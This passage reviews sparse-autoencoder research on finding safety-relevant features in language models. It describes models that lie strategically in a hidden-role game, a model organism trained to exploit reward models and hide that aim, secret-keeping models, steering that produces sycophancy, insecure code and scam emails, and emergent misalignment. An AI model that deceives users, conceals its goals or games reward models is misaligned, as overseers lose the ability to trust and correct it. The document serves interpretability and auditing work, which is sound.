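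The boundary between words and concepts is also blurred. Dooms and Wilhelm classed a latent for "solved", "addressed" and "resolved" as a collection of single tokens, while Zeng and colleagues give "support", "backed" and "endorsed" as a prime example of a concept. Both latents would track a meaning shared by several words, and could do so without using the surrounding text.

Latents that track grammar can also represent something more abstract than a list of words. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) used a probe (a simple classifier) to identify parts of speech from a small subset of latents with 88% accuracy. A control probe with random labels reached 54%, so memorised words explain some of the result but probably not most of it. A latent for verbs can represent a category that the model learned, even though it is irrelevant to most safety questions.

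### How much context a latent uses

In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) propose a measure that estimates how widely the influence on a latent is spread over the preceding text, without requiring anyone to judge labels.

Suppose latent *a* fires with strength *z<sub>a</sub>* at position *T*. For each position *t* up to and including *T*, they calculate how much a small change in that token's starting vector *x<sub>t</sub>* would change the latent's strength. They then convert the results into shares of influence and take the entropy of those shares:

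$$J_a(t) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial z_a}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert_2^2, \qquad p_a(t) = \frac{J_a(t)}{\sum_{t'} J_a(t')}, \qquad H_a = -\sum_t p_a(t)\log_2 p_a(t)$$

*H<sub>a</sub>* is the nonlocality, in bits. It is 0 if one token has all the influence, 2 if four tokens have equal influence, and 7 if all 128 tokens in the usual window have equal influence. Each latent's figure is the average over its strongest firings, normally 32 of them.

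In the middle of Gemma 2 2B, a latent for the name "Robert" scores near the bottom of the range. A latent for words that introduce relative clauses scores 3.2 bits, equivalent to about nine tokens with equal influence, and one for expressions of uncertainty scores 5.0 bits, equivalent to 32. Lin and colleagues point out that two latents could both be labelled "beauty" although one fires on the word itself and the other on a description of a beautiful scene. An auditor would therefore need more than the labels to tell them apart.

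They tested the measure on 100 latents that fire more often on reasoning than on other text. They inserted the words most associated with each latent into unrelated passages and checked whether it fired. The latents that words alone could trigger had only modestly lower nonlocality (4.38 bits against 4.68 in one layer of a DeepSeek reasoning model). Given one latent of each kind, the measure identified the context-dependent one 73% to 84% of the time, depending on the layer, so it is useful for ranking latents but a poor basis for a strict cut-off.

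It also measures spread, not distance. If a latent depended entirely on an opening bracket 100 tokens back, its nonlocality would be zero.

### How features change with depth

In Gemma 2 2B, nonlocality rises through the early layers and levels off around layers 13 to 16 of 26. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in other models with 0.5 billion to 9 billion parameters. The full activations broadly follow the same curve when measured the same way, which suggests that the model itself uses more context as depth increases.

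Surface features also change with depth. *SLAM* (2026), which steers models with latents for linguistic properties, reports that latents for word forms in Gemma 2 2B tend to peak by layer 7, while those for sentence structure and tense peak at layers 13 and 14. Since the search stopped at layer 14, the true peaks could be later.

Token-level features may become prominent again near the output, where the model has to choose a word. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compares latents with the model's vectors for reading and writing tokens. Encoder directions closely match the vectors for input tokens in early layers, and this match weakens with depth. The match between decoder directions and output tokens starts near zero and grows. Language-specific features show a similar tendency. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie,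 Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) found 540 latents in Llama 3.2 1B, out of about two million, that were each specific to one language. Most were in the middle to late layers, whereas latents shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle ones.

In the ScopeSAE table, most of the concept latents come from layers 3 to 5 and many token-level ones come from layers 9 to 11. This seems to contradict the usual picture, but Zeng and colleagues caution that their method finds the layer with the most influence on the next prediction, which may not be the one where the model represents a property most strongly. The figures for roles in context also rest on only about six latents.

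### Whether models rely on surface features

A catalogue could contain many surface features because the model depends on them. Cho and colleagues tested this by ablating single-token latents one at a time, choosing those whose decoder directions pointed clearly towards one token. In 178 of the 208 layers they tested, ablating these latents lowered the model's score for the matching token significantly more than ablating comparable latents did.

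In Gemma 2 2B, ablations in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's final score 13 to 30 times as much as those in the first quarter. Early ablations did more to disrupt later layers. Most effects were small. Only 13% of the latents for ordinary nouns, the largest group, changed the token's score by more than 0.1, compared with 58% of those for numbers.

The results also differed between families of SAEs. For 96% to 98% of latents in LlamaScope, a public set of SAEs for Llama models, ablation barely changed the token's rank among the model's internal predictions, presumably because other latents carried the same information. For Google's Gemma Scope, the figure was 62% to 71% on two Gemma 2 models and 91% on Gemma 3 1B. The two families were trained on different language models, which may explain part of the gap. But SAEs trained in different ways on the same Gemma models also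 gave different results, and Cho and colleagues suspect that the training recipe is responsible. So an auditor who ablates a latent and sees no effect can't assume that the model doesn't use the information.

Ablating a whole group of latents gets around some of this duplication. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on two small Pythia models at seven points during the models' training. In each model, they found about 50 latents whose firing patterns stayed stable through most of training. Those in early layers mainly marked byte boundaries and word forms, while those in later layers tracked discourse structure.

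With the smaller model's activations replaced by SAE reconstructions, ablating all 51 of these latents raised its prediction error by 0.90 nats. (A nat is a unit of prediction error, and the unmodified model's error is about 2.9.) Ablating 52 other latents that came from the same layers and fired about as often made almost no difference. In the larger model, the corresponding increases were 0.52 and 0.24 nats. The latents for byte boundaries accounted for most of the increase in error, which is good evidence that these models rely on surface form.

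Both experiments are somewhat biased towards surface features, though, because they measure next-token prediction on ordinary text, where spelling and grammar matter at almost every position. Stecher and colleagues also tracked only latents that fire on at least 0.5% of tokens, a threshold that would probably have excluded a latent for concealing information from a user.

### SAEs trained on random networks

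Another way to find out where surface features come from is to train SAEs on an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the trained models and copies with random weights. They then had a language model label 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

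In the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector, so that a word's vector no longer identified it.

A random network can produce readable latents because it still transforms each token consistently. Language may already have the sparse structure that SAEs look for, and the network may preserve or even strengthen that structure. Heap and colleagues found some support for both possibilities in toy models but did not determine which matters more.

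In the random copies, latents tended to fire on one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained models they fired on more tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well capture things that only trained models contain. But a clear label on a single-token latent is poor evidence of a learned computation, since similar latents also appear in untrained models.

### The model or the training method

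If a catalogue's contents depended only on the model, changing the SAE's training objective should leave the share of surface features roughly the same. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two SAEs trained with different objectives on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B. The first is an ordinary SAE trained to reconstruct each token's activation, and the second is trained to reconstruct the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Both have 65,536 latents and used the same billion tokens of text.

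They then took 1,000 random latents from each SAE and looked at ten strong examples per latent, each from a different document. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of its examples shared a concept or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. In the ordinary SAE, 17.2% of latents passed, compared with 34.8% in the one trained on averages.

The rest are not all surface features, because the sample covered the whole catalogue, including any latents with no clear pattern. Averaging also favours topics over grammar, because it blurs the differences between neighbouring tokens. Neither percentage measures the model's own share of high-level features, but the share doubled even though the model was the same in both cases.

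The objective also affected what the latents could detect. Wang and colleagues tested for backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. After they removed telltale words such as "wait", the best latent in the averaged SAE still found 66% of cases, while ordinary SAEs found under 5%. An auditor who relied on a latent from an ordinary SAE would miss nearly all backtracking that avoided the usual words.

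The evidence suggests that surface form is prominent in the model and that ordinary SAE training exaggerates it. The ablations and the similarity between full and shortened inputs show that models carry a lot of information about recent tokens, which they need to predict the next one. But the number of latents devoted to that information depends on the SAE. A lookup table can absorb much of it, and averaging over passages can double the share of high-level latents. The number of surface features in a catalogue is therefore a poor measure of how much of the model's processing concerns surface form.

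Setting surface features aside is of limited help to an auditor. If 17.2% of a million latents are high-level, 172,000 remain. Reading them at one minute each would take almost a year and a half of full-time work, and most will concern subjects with no bearing on safety. Some surface features also matter. Lin and colleagues found that 21 of 25 latents used to defend a model against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals) responded only to the start of the text.

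## How many features are tied to refusal, deception and harmful content

Several researchers have searched SAEs for latents connected with one kind of behaviour, and they report between one and about 70 per SAE. These make up less than 0.3% of each SAE's latents, except that Weng and colleagues found 5.7% in an SAE trained on text about the subjects they were counting. But the selection methods differ widely, and nobody has tested most of these latents to see whether they affect what a model does.

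### Safety-relevant features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known search dates from May 2024 and used Claude 3 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents that might relate to ways a language model could cause harm. They found some for security flaws and backdoors in code, bias, sycophancy, deception, power-seeking, and dangerous or criminal content such as biological weapons. Their appendix lists 90 of these latents, 68 from the largest SAE and 22 from the smallest.

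Those figures are about 0.0002% of the largest catalogue and 0.002% of the smallest. Neither is an estimate of how many safety-relevant latents the model has, because Templeton and colleagues picked the 90 by hand and did not try to find every such latent.

They also used "safety-relevant" loosely. The deception group includes latents for people fooling others and for getting close to someone with an ulterior motive, but also one for text that expresses an opinion, which is probably common online. The group on the dangers of AI includes a latent for *Universal Paperclips*, a computer game about making paperclips.

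Templeton and colleagues tested some of these latents by steering, as they did with the Golden Gate Bridge latent. They held each one at a multiple of its maximum natural strength.

| Latent | Multiple of maximum | Normal output | Output with steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security flaws in code | 5 | A correct C program | A program that reserves one byte too few and never frees its memory |
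| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Tells a user that "stop and smell the roses" is an old saying | Credits the user with the saying and calls them a genius |
| Scam emails | 10 | Declines to write an email asking for money | Writes an email asking for a million dollars |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Says it has forgotten a word, as the user asked | Repeats the word and explains that it can't forget |
| AI assistants | −2 | Describes itself as an AI made by Anthropic | Describes itself as a person |

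These effects are clear, but producing them usually took steering strengths well outside the natural range. Templeton and colleagues suspect that this is because a latent normally fires together with several related ones, while steering changes only one. The experiments therefore show that forcing a latent up can produce a behaviour, but not that the same latent is responsible when the model misbehaves unprompted. When Templeton and colleagues set a latent for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum, the model alternated between writing racist abuse and expressing disgust at it, but they note that this doesn't mean the model would write such things in normal use.

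The internal-conflict latent is the most useful example for an auditor because a search of the labels for "lying" or "deception" would not have found it. It fires on stories about people facing a dilemma. The researchers found it by taking a prompt that reliably led the model to say something false and looking at which latents were active just before the false answer.

In another example, a topic latent contributed to a refusal. Someone asked how to make methamphetamine, and the latent that contributed most to the word "cannot" as the model began to refuse fires on descriptions of drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence.

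A latent can also be active for harmless reasons. Questions such as "How are you doing?" activated latents for ghosts, robots, and AI escaping human control, none of which fired on a similar question about the weather. Templeton and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of malice. For instance, a model might use a latent for dangerous AI when explaining that it is not dangerous itself.

The researchers say many of these features seem plausibly useful for safety, but that they have not shown any to be useful.

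### Refusal

Refusal is easier to study than deception because researchers can trigger it at will and recognise it in the output. He et al. looked for the latent that best controls refusal in each of two small Qwen3 chat models.

To choose a layer, they computed candidate refusal directions at each layer and several token positions by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then chose the direction whose removal did most to stop the model refusing harmful requests. The direction also had to cause refusals when added to activations on harmless requests, and removing it had to leave other answers almost unchanged. They excluded the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might only suppress the words of a refusal. They selected layer 18 in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and layer 19 in the 4-billion-parameter one.

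At that layer, they ran the refused hacking request through the SAE and kept the latents that fired on at least five tokens of the refusal. They then tried steering with each of these latents and kept the most effective one. The larger model's SAEs have about 16,000 latents, so one latent is 0.006% of the total. The smaller model has SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, so one latent is between 0.002% and 0.006%.

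The researchers set out to select one latent, so finding one is little evidence of how many take part in refusal. But steering a single latent can have a large effect. On a mixed set of prompts, steering raised the larger model's refusals of harmful requests from 76% to 93%, and of harmless requests from 1% to 29%. On another set, made to catch over-cautious refusals, refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 52%. The latent seems to make the model refuse more in general, rather than recognise harm better.

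Steering with a random latent, used as the control, cut refusals of harmful requests to about 1% or 2%. This steering probably damaged the model's output in general, so the unsteered model is the better comparison.

The way He and colleagues measured refusal is also a weakness. They counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" anywhere, even if the model then went on to help.

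### A refusal direction made of polite wording

In November 2026, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) made it clearer how much the opening words matter. It studied a different kind of refusal, in which the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model declines a factual question because it doesn't know the answer. Of 784 questions, the model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and refused 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all began with "As of my knowledge cutoff".

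Kazei trained a probe on a model's activation at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. The probe was right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for the best classifier that saw only the question. The probe's weights give a direction in activation space that points towards refusal.

To see what this direction consists of, Kazei used a public SAE with 32,768 latents for the model's last layer and ranked the latents in three ways:

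- how strongly they fired when the refusal direction itself went through the encoder
- how closely their decoder directions matched it
- how much more they fired before refusals than before wrong answers

Seven latents stood out, or about 0.02% of the catalogue. All of them concern register, the tone or formality of language. One is for hedges about time and fired before 82% of refusals and 12% of wrong answers. Another is for official language such as "hereby" and "respectfully" and fired before 97% of refusals and 40% of wrong answers. The other five cover apologies, polite words such as "may" and "please" (two latents), the first person, and the opening word "As".

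Only the latent for "As", number 2191, was in the top eight of all three rankings. Kazei added its direction to the last prompt token of 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. A refusal opening was the most likely first word for none of the 30 answers at low strength, but for all 30 at a higher strength. Steering with the apology latent at similar strengths never made the model begin with "sorry", although that latent had fired before 97% of refusals.

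But only about a third of the steered answers ended up as refusals, and the rest answered the question after the usual opening words of a refusal. Kazei got about the same proportion by forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations. The latent therefore seems to affect the rest of the answer only through the first word.

Latent 2191 does not fit neatly into the division between surface, topic and behaviour features, because it could count as all three. The words it promotes suggest a surface feature for "as" in English and Chinese. The prompts that activate it most are questions about recent albums and films, so a label based on them would probably make it a topic feature. Changing it can also make the model decline to answer, which makes it a behaviour feature. An auditor who filtered out latents for common words would discard it, and a search for "refusal"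 might well miss it. The apology latent, by contrast, looks like a refusal feature, but there is no evidence that it causes refusals.

The categories are still useful for describing latents, but using them as a filter is risky because a latent for polite wording can help produce a safety behaviour.

The result also matters for the phrase-matching used by He and colleagues, because a latent that only made the model start with "As an AI" would score well on their measure, even if the model then complied in most of its answers. Their latents come from much earlier layers and may do more than change the opening words, but phrase-matching can't show whether they do.

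Kazei did not test whether refusals of harmful requests use the same direction. The SAE was built for the base model, before chat training, and captures only about half the variance in these activations. The evidence for Kazei's seven latents is mainly correlational, except for latent 2191.

Kazei also searched the same catalogue for a latent that marks confident wrong answers, which made up 51% of the model's output, and found none. The best candidate fired on words about winning awards. It was active on 22% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones, apparently because the model knows little about obscure award winners. Another SAE or another layer might still contain a latent that marks wrong answers.

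### Concealment

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) found that latents with deception-related labels rarely fired when models lied strategically, so searching labels for "deception" may miscount the features involved. The alternative is to start from examples of the behaviour and see which latents respond.

Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* builds on an earlier analysis of this kind, which found 43 latents that separate concealment from confession. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a known flaw so they can test methods of detecting it. This one, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, learned to exploit the biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide this aim when asked about it.

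The analysis used 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that conceals the aim and one that admits it. Hoffend ran each answer through the model without the prompt, averaged the layer 50 activations over its tokens, and put the average through an SAE with 65,536 latents. Hoffend then used a statistical test to compare each latent's strength on the two kinds of answer.

With this many tests, luck becomes a serious problem. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 3,300 of the 65,536 latents could pass even if none of them had anything to do with concealment. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the acceptable error rate by the number of tests:

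$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

A latent now passes only if a difference as large as the one observed would arise by luck less than about once in 1.3 million tests. The chance of even one false alarm in the whole catalogue is then at most 5%. The 43 latents that passed make up 0.07% of the SAE. (The exact number may be slightly off, because one of the five examples given as passing has a *p*-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold.)

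The share is probably much higher among latents that were active at all. Only 54 latents had a *p*-value below 0.001. If every latent fired regularly, chance alone would produce about 66, so most latents were probably inactive on these answers.

The number of latents that pass, 43, also depends on the amount of data. At this threshold, a latent passes only if the difference between the two kinds of answer is at least about 4.9 times its standard error. With a quarter as many answers, the standard error would double, and a latent that had only just passed would fail by a wide margin. With four times as many, weaker latents would pass too.

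The correction reduces chance findings, but it doesn't rule out features that respond to differences in wording. One of the 43 features fires on stock phrases in which an assistant describes itself, such as "As an AI language model". Another fires on answers that praise the question and then change the subject. Both features plausibly track evasion, but they could equally be responding to the writing style of the concealing answers.

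Comparing the results with those from the original Llama model, which has no hidden aim, helps separate the two explanations. Hoffend gave that model the same answers as input. The figures below are the average strength on concealing answers minus the average on confessing ones.

| Latent | Trained model | Original model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 6725 (stock self-description) | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
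| 53054 (praise, then a change of subject) | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 (did not pass the correction) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

Any difference in the original model must come from the text. The text accounts for about half the effect for the praise latent and all of it for latent 57634. For the top two rows, nearly all the difference appeared with training. The later analysis found that latents associated with deflection appeared only after a stage of adversarial training, and that training the model to exploit reward models did not produce them.

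Even a latent that appeared with training might not represent an intention to conceal. The answer pairs seem to come from the data that taught the model to conceal, so a latent could mark the style that training rewarded. The model also read each answer without its question, so nothing in the input showed what the answer was avoiding. The concealment latents showed no difference on a different dataset, which was about exploiting reward models rather than hiding the exploitation, so they don't simply mark any answer that training favoured. No one steered or ablated the 43 latents.

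The signal also vanished when the analysis covered whole conversations instead of final answers. The model may represent concealment only while it is giving the answer, but averaging over the whole conversation would also weaken the signal. Both versions of a conversation share the same earlier turns, so if the answer makes up a tenth of the tokens, averaging over all of them shrinks the difference to roughly a tenth. An auditor who averages over long transcripts could therefore miss latents that are easy to see in the answers alone.

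### Safety features in reward models

Developers have good reason to inspect the internal features of reward models, because reward models' scores shape the language models trained with them. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models based on Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and an SAE with 16,384 latents for each.

Their data consisted of about 102,000 pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which one response is marked as preferred, mostly on grounds of safety. For each latent *i*, they added up its strength over all the preferred responses, *h*<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup>, and over all the rejected ones, *h*<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup>, using only the last token of each sentence. The contrast score is

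$$s_i = \frac{h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}}{h_i^{+} + h_i^{-} + C}$$

where *C* is the average of the two totals' sum over all latents. A score near 1 means that the latent fires mainly on preferred responses, and a score near −1 that it fires mainly on rejected ones.

The constant *C* keeps a latent that fired only once or twice from ranking at the top. If *C* is 100, a latent with a total of 300 on preferred responses and 100 on rejected ones scores 200/500, or 0.4. A latent with a total of 5, all on rejected responses, scores −5/105, or about −0.05. This is sensible protection against noise, but a rare latent for some unusual kind of harm would also rank far down the list.

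GPT-4o then rated the latents with the largest scores, positive or negative, from 1 (no relevance to safety) to 5 (strongly related, for example unsafe content or refusal). Shi and colleagues kept the latents rated 5. To check the ratings, they also had people rate 500 random latents. The human and GPT-4o ratings matched for more than 80% of these and never differed by more than two points.

They ended up with 32 latents, or 0.2% of the catalogue. These include latents for refusing to help with crimes, for protecting personal data, for insults and for hacking, so the list mixes topics with behaviours. One latent for avoiding harmful content responded when an assistant refused to give tips for a "backstab" in a video game.

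The researchers chose to use 32 latents, and also tried 16 and 64. They used each set of latents to find the training pairs that most clearly favoured safe behaviour, swapped the preferred and rejected labels on 5% of the pairs, and retrained the smaller reward model. Its score on a safety benchmark fell from 92.3 to 70.3 with 16 latents, 71.8 with 32 and 65.7 with 64. Swapping labels on random pairs had almost no effect, so the latents can be used to find data that matters for safety. But these results don't show that 32 is the total number of relevant latents.

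The total number could be much larger. GPT-4o rated most of the 100 latents with the highest contrast scores at or near 5, while its ratings of 100 random latents were spread more evenly across the scale. This spread suggests that quite a few latents outside the 32 would also count as safety-related. That would not be surprising, since Shi and colleagues, like Weng and colleagues, used safety data to train the SAE.

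In a direct test of one latent, multiplying its strength by five raised the reward for preferred responses by an average of 1.04 on 20 safety pairs, but by only 0.02 on 20 ordinary chat pairs. This is good evidence that the latent affects reward much more on safety pairs than on ordinary chat, though the sample is small and the result doesn't establish the same for the other 31 latents.

### Why the counts cannot be averaged

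| Source | Model | Latents in the SAE | How the latents were selected | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.6 million | By hand, for possible relevance to harm | 68 | 0.0002% |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 million | By hand, for possible relevance to harm | 22 | 0.002% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | about 16,000 | Best at causing refusals | 1 | 0.006% |
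| Kazei | Qwen3-1.7B | 32,768 | Three rankings against a refusal direction | 7 | 0.02% |
| Hoffend | Llama 3.3 70B, trained to conceal | 65,536 | Bonferroni-corrected comparison of answers | 43 | 0.07% |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 3.2 reward models | 16,384 | Contrast score, then a rating of 5 | 32 | 0.2% |

All these counts are small, and each comes from a single layer. In most cases, the researchers looked only for the clearest examples, so the counts leave out weaker or rarer latents. They may also include latents that don't belong. Few of the latents have passed a causal test: the one refusal latent, one of Kazei's seven, one of the reward-model latents and some of those in Claude 3 Sonnet.

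These counts, however, measure different quantities. He et al. counted latents that cause refusals, Hoffend counted latents that differ between two sets of answers, and Templeton et al. counted latents on subjects that might matter. The same latent could appear in several counts. For example, the reward-model list already includes a latent for refusing, so adding a count for refusal to a count for harmful content could include it twice.

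SAE size also distorts the shares. The two rows for Claude 3 Sonnet describe the same layer, but their shares differ by a factor of ten.

An average across the studies would mostly reflect these choices. With one row per study, using the larger SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, the mean share is about 0.06%. If Shi and colleagues had chosen 64 latents instead of 32, the mean would be about 0.10%. In a catalogue of a million latents, that would add roughly 390 relevant ones, even though none of the models had changed.

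## Choosing features by label, contrast and comparison between models

Excluding the SAE trained on safety text, the reported shares imply that between two and about 2,000 latents in a catalogue of a million are relevant. To find them, an auditor has to rank the latents and read from the top of the list. The easiest rankings to produce use only the latents' labels or records of when they fire, without intervening on the model.

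### Searching the labels

The simplest method is to search the labels for words such as "deception" and read the matches. This takes seconds and doesn't require running the model. A language model can also do the matching, which helps with synonyms. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) includes a prompt for picking out latents that might reveal a user's gender. The prompt covers only latents with strong and explicit indicators, such as pronouns, so it would probably exclude a latent that tracks gender through subtler cues.

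A label describes the text that a latent fires on, and a model can lie without writing anything about lying. DeLeeuw and colleagues tested how much this matters with a game adapted from *Secret Hitler*, in which players hide their allegiance. Each model received an invented transcript of earlier rounds, in which it was secretly the fascist leader and the other players were demanding to know its side. It could tell the truth and probably lose, or claim to be a liberal and perhaps win. All 38 models lied at least once, though each was tested only 2 to 30 times.

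The researchers then checked which latents fired in a Gemma 2 model, using Google's public SAEs. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive during most of the lies. Of the latents they expected to fire, only the one for secrecy in interactions did so reliably. The researchers also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents related to deception. Turning these all the way down did not stop the model from lying about its role, although the same tool could stop it from mentioning bananas.

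The main lesson for an auditor is that inactive "deception" latents are not evidence of honesty. But the researchers chose these latents by their labels, so the study does not rule out a latent that tracks lying. A latent with a wrong or unrelated label could have fired on every lie. The failure of steering is also weak evidence, since other latents may carry the same information.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond games. The prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win, and falsely claiming allegiance is a normal move in this game. The model's internal state may differ when it misleads a user who expects the truth. DeLeeuw and colleagues describe their findings as preliminary.

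### Ranking by contrast

Another approach is to rank latents by when they fire and read the labels afterwards. In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model with 70 billion parameters 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade or refused, and scored each latent *j* by the difference between its average strengths in the two groups:

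$$\text{contrast}_j = \left|\,\bar{a}_j^{\text{trade}} - \bar{a}_j^{\text{refuse}}\,\right|$$

The two groups of responses separated fairly clearly in plots of the latents' activity. A parallel analysis used an SAE for a smaller Llama model, where the top latents had labels such as "financial trading transactions", "trade execution code patterns" and "quantity fields in structured data". These latents might separate any order to buy shares from a refusal, even if the trade were legal.

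Matched pairs, like those in Weng and colleagues' safety filter, remove some of these unwanted differences. But an auditor can't write pairs for a behaviour that nobody has thought of.

### Discounting common features

Latents that fire strongly on almost everything can crowd the top of a ranking. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, deal with this by borrowing an idea from search engines, which give more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. They score a latent *f* as

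$$\text{score}(f) = \left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} a_f(i)\right)\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

*S* is a chosen set of token positions in the conversation, *a<sub>f</sub>(i)* is the latent's strength at position *i*, and *d<sub>f</sub>* is the fraction of tokens on which the latent fires in a large collection of text. The first factor is the latent's average strength in the conversation, and the second is larger for rarer latents.

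Suppose a latent for general chat formatting has an average strength of 12 and fires on 30% of ordinary tokens. With natural logarithms, it scores 12 × 1.20, or about 14. A latent for gold jewellery with an average strength of 3 that fires on one token in 10,000 scores 3 × 9.21, or about 28, so it ranks higher with a quarter of the average strength. The logarithm keeps the correction for rarity moderate, so making the jewellery latent another thousand times rarer would less than double its score.

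The formula needs no matched pair, so the auditor doesn't have to guess the behaviour in advance. But it favours anything unusual about the conversation, including its subject. The scores also depend on the collection of text used for *d<sub>f</sub>*. A refusal latent would score lower if that text contained many refusals.

Cywiński and colleagues tested the ranking on three kinds of model that they had trained to use a secret while denying that they knew it:

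- a version of Gemma 2 9B that gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it
- a version of Llama 3.3 70B that obeys an extra instruction written in base64 but won't reveal what it says
- a version of Gemma 2 9B that answers as though it knows the user's gender

A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It had to guess the secret from one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the labels of the top latents, and it was told what kind of secret to look for. For gender it chose between two answers, and for the hidden instruction it had five guesses.

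On ordinary prompts, information from the models' activations generally improved the guesses. The same information from the original models, which hadn't learned the secrets, didn't help, except slightly with base64, which Llama could already partly decode. The prompts alone therefore can't explain most of the improvement. But lists of words worked better than latent labels. One source of words was the logit lens, which converts an activation into the words it would make the model predict. Labels tend to be broader, which is a disadvantage when the secret is a single word.

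When the auditor asked for the secret directly, the latents were less useful. A model can refuse such a question without representing the answer, so there may be nothing for the SAE to find. A method that used no internal information did much better. The auditor wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. This revealed the hidden instruction or the user's gender over 90% of the time, but almost no method worked for the secret word.

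### From 2.1 million latents to ten

An auditor with two versions of a model can look for latents that changed between them, a method called model comparison or model diffing. The best-known example is a study of emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In one case, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained to give wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

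Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the latents responsible. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They then fine-tuned nine copies of GPT-4o, one on insecure code and the others on obviously wrong advice in eight areas, including health and law. For each latent, they calculated how much its average strength rose on 44 test prompts:

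$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{m=1}^{9}\left(\bar{a}_j^{(m)} - \bar{a}_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Here *m* indexes the fine-tuned models, and each average covers all tokens except those in the system message. The 1,000 latents with the largest increases were kept.

They next steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. They then tested each of the 40 at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 times the typical size of an activation, and chose the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They kept the ten latents that had the most effect on misalignment.

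| Stage | Latents left | Share of the catalogue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full SAE | 2.1 million | 100% |
| Largest rise after fine-tuning | 1,000 | 0.05% |
| Strongest effect at a fixed steering strength | 40 | 0.002% |
| Strongest effect at an adjusted steering strength | 10 | 0.0005% |

Steering with these latents in the opposite direction also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The table below lists the ten latents in order of their original ranking by Δ on the test prompts, which is shown in the second column. The four strongest latents come first. The third column gives each latent's rank when Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on examples from the fine-tuning data.

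| Latent | Rank on test prompts | Rank on fine-tuning data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Satire and sarcastic reported speech | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic fictional characters | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Playing things down | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Fan fiction with conflict | 274 | below 1,000 |
| The opposite of common sense | 340 | 795 |
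| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

None of these descriptions mentions deception, and several sound harmless, so a label search would probably have missed most of them. The toxic persona latent fires most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters, and it also fires on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without scruples. The latent's strength distinguished a jailbreak of this kind from one of another kind in 93% of pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice makes it act like them.

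Most of the reduction comes from ranking by Δ, which cuts the catalogue by a factor of 2,100 before anyone steers the model. An auditor who read the top 100 latents without steering would find the four strongest among them. The same is true of the ranking on fine-tuning data, which is encouraging because that ranking doesn't require prompts that reveal the misbehaviour. But the auditor would still have to recognise a latent for sarcastic advice as a warning sign.

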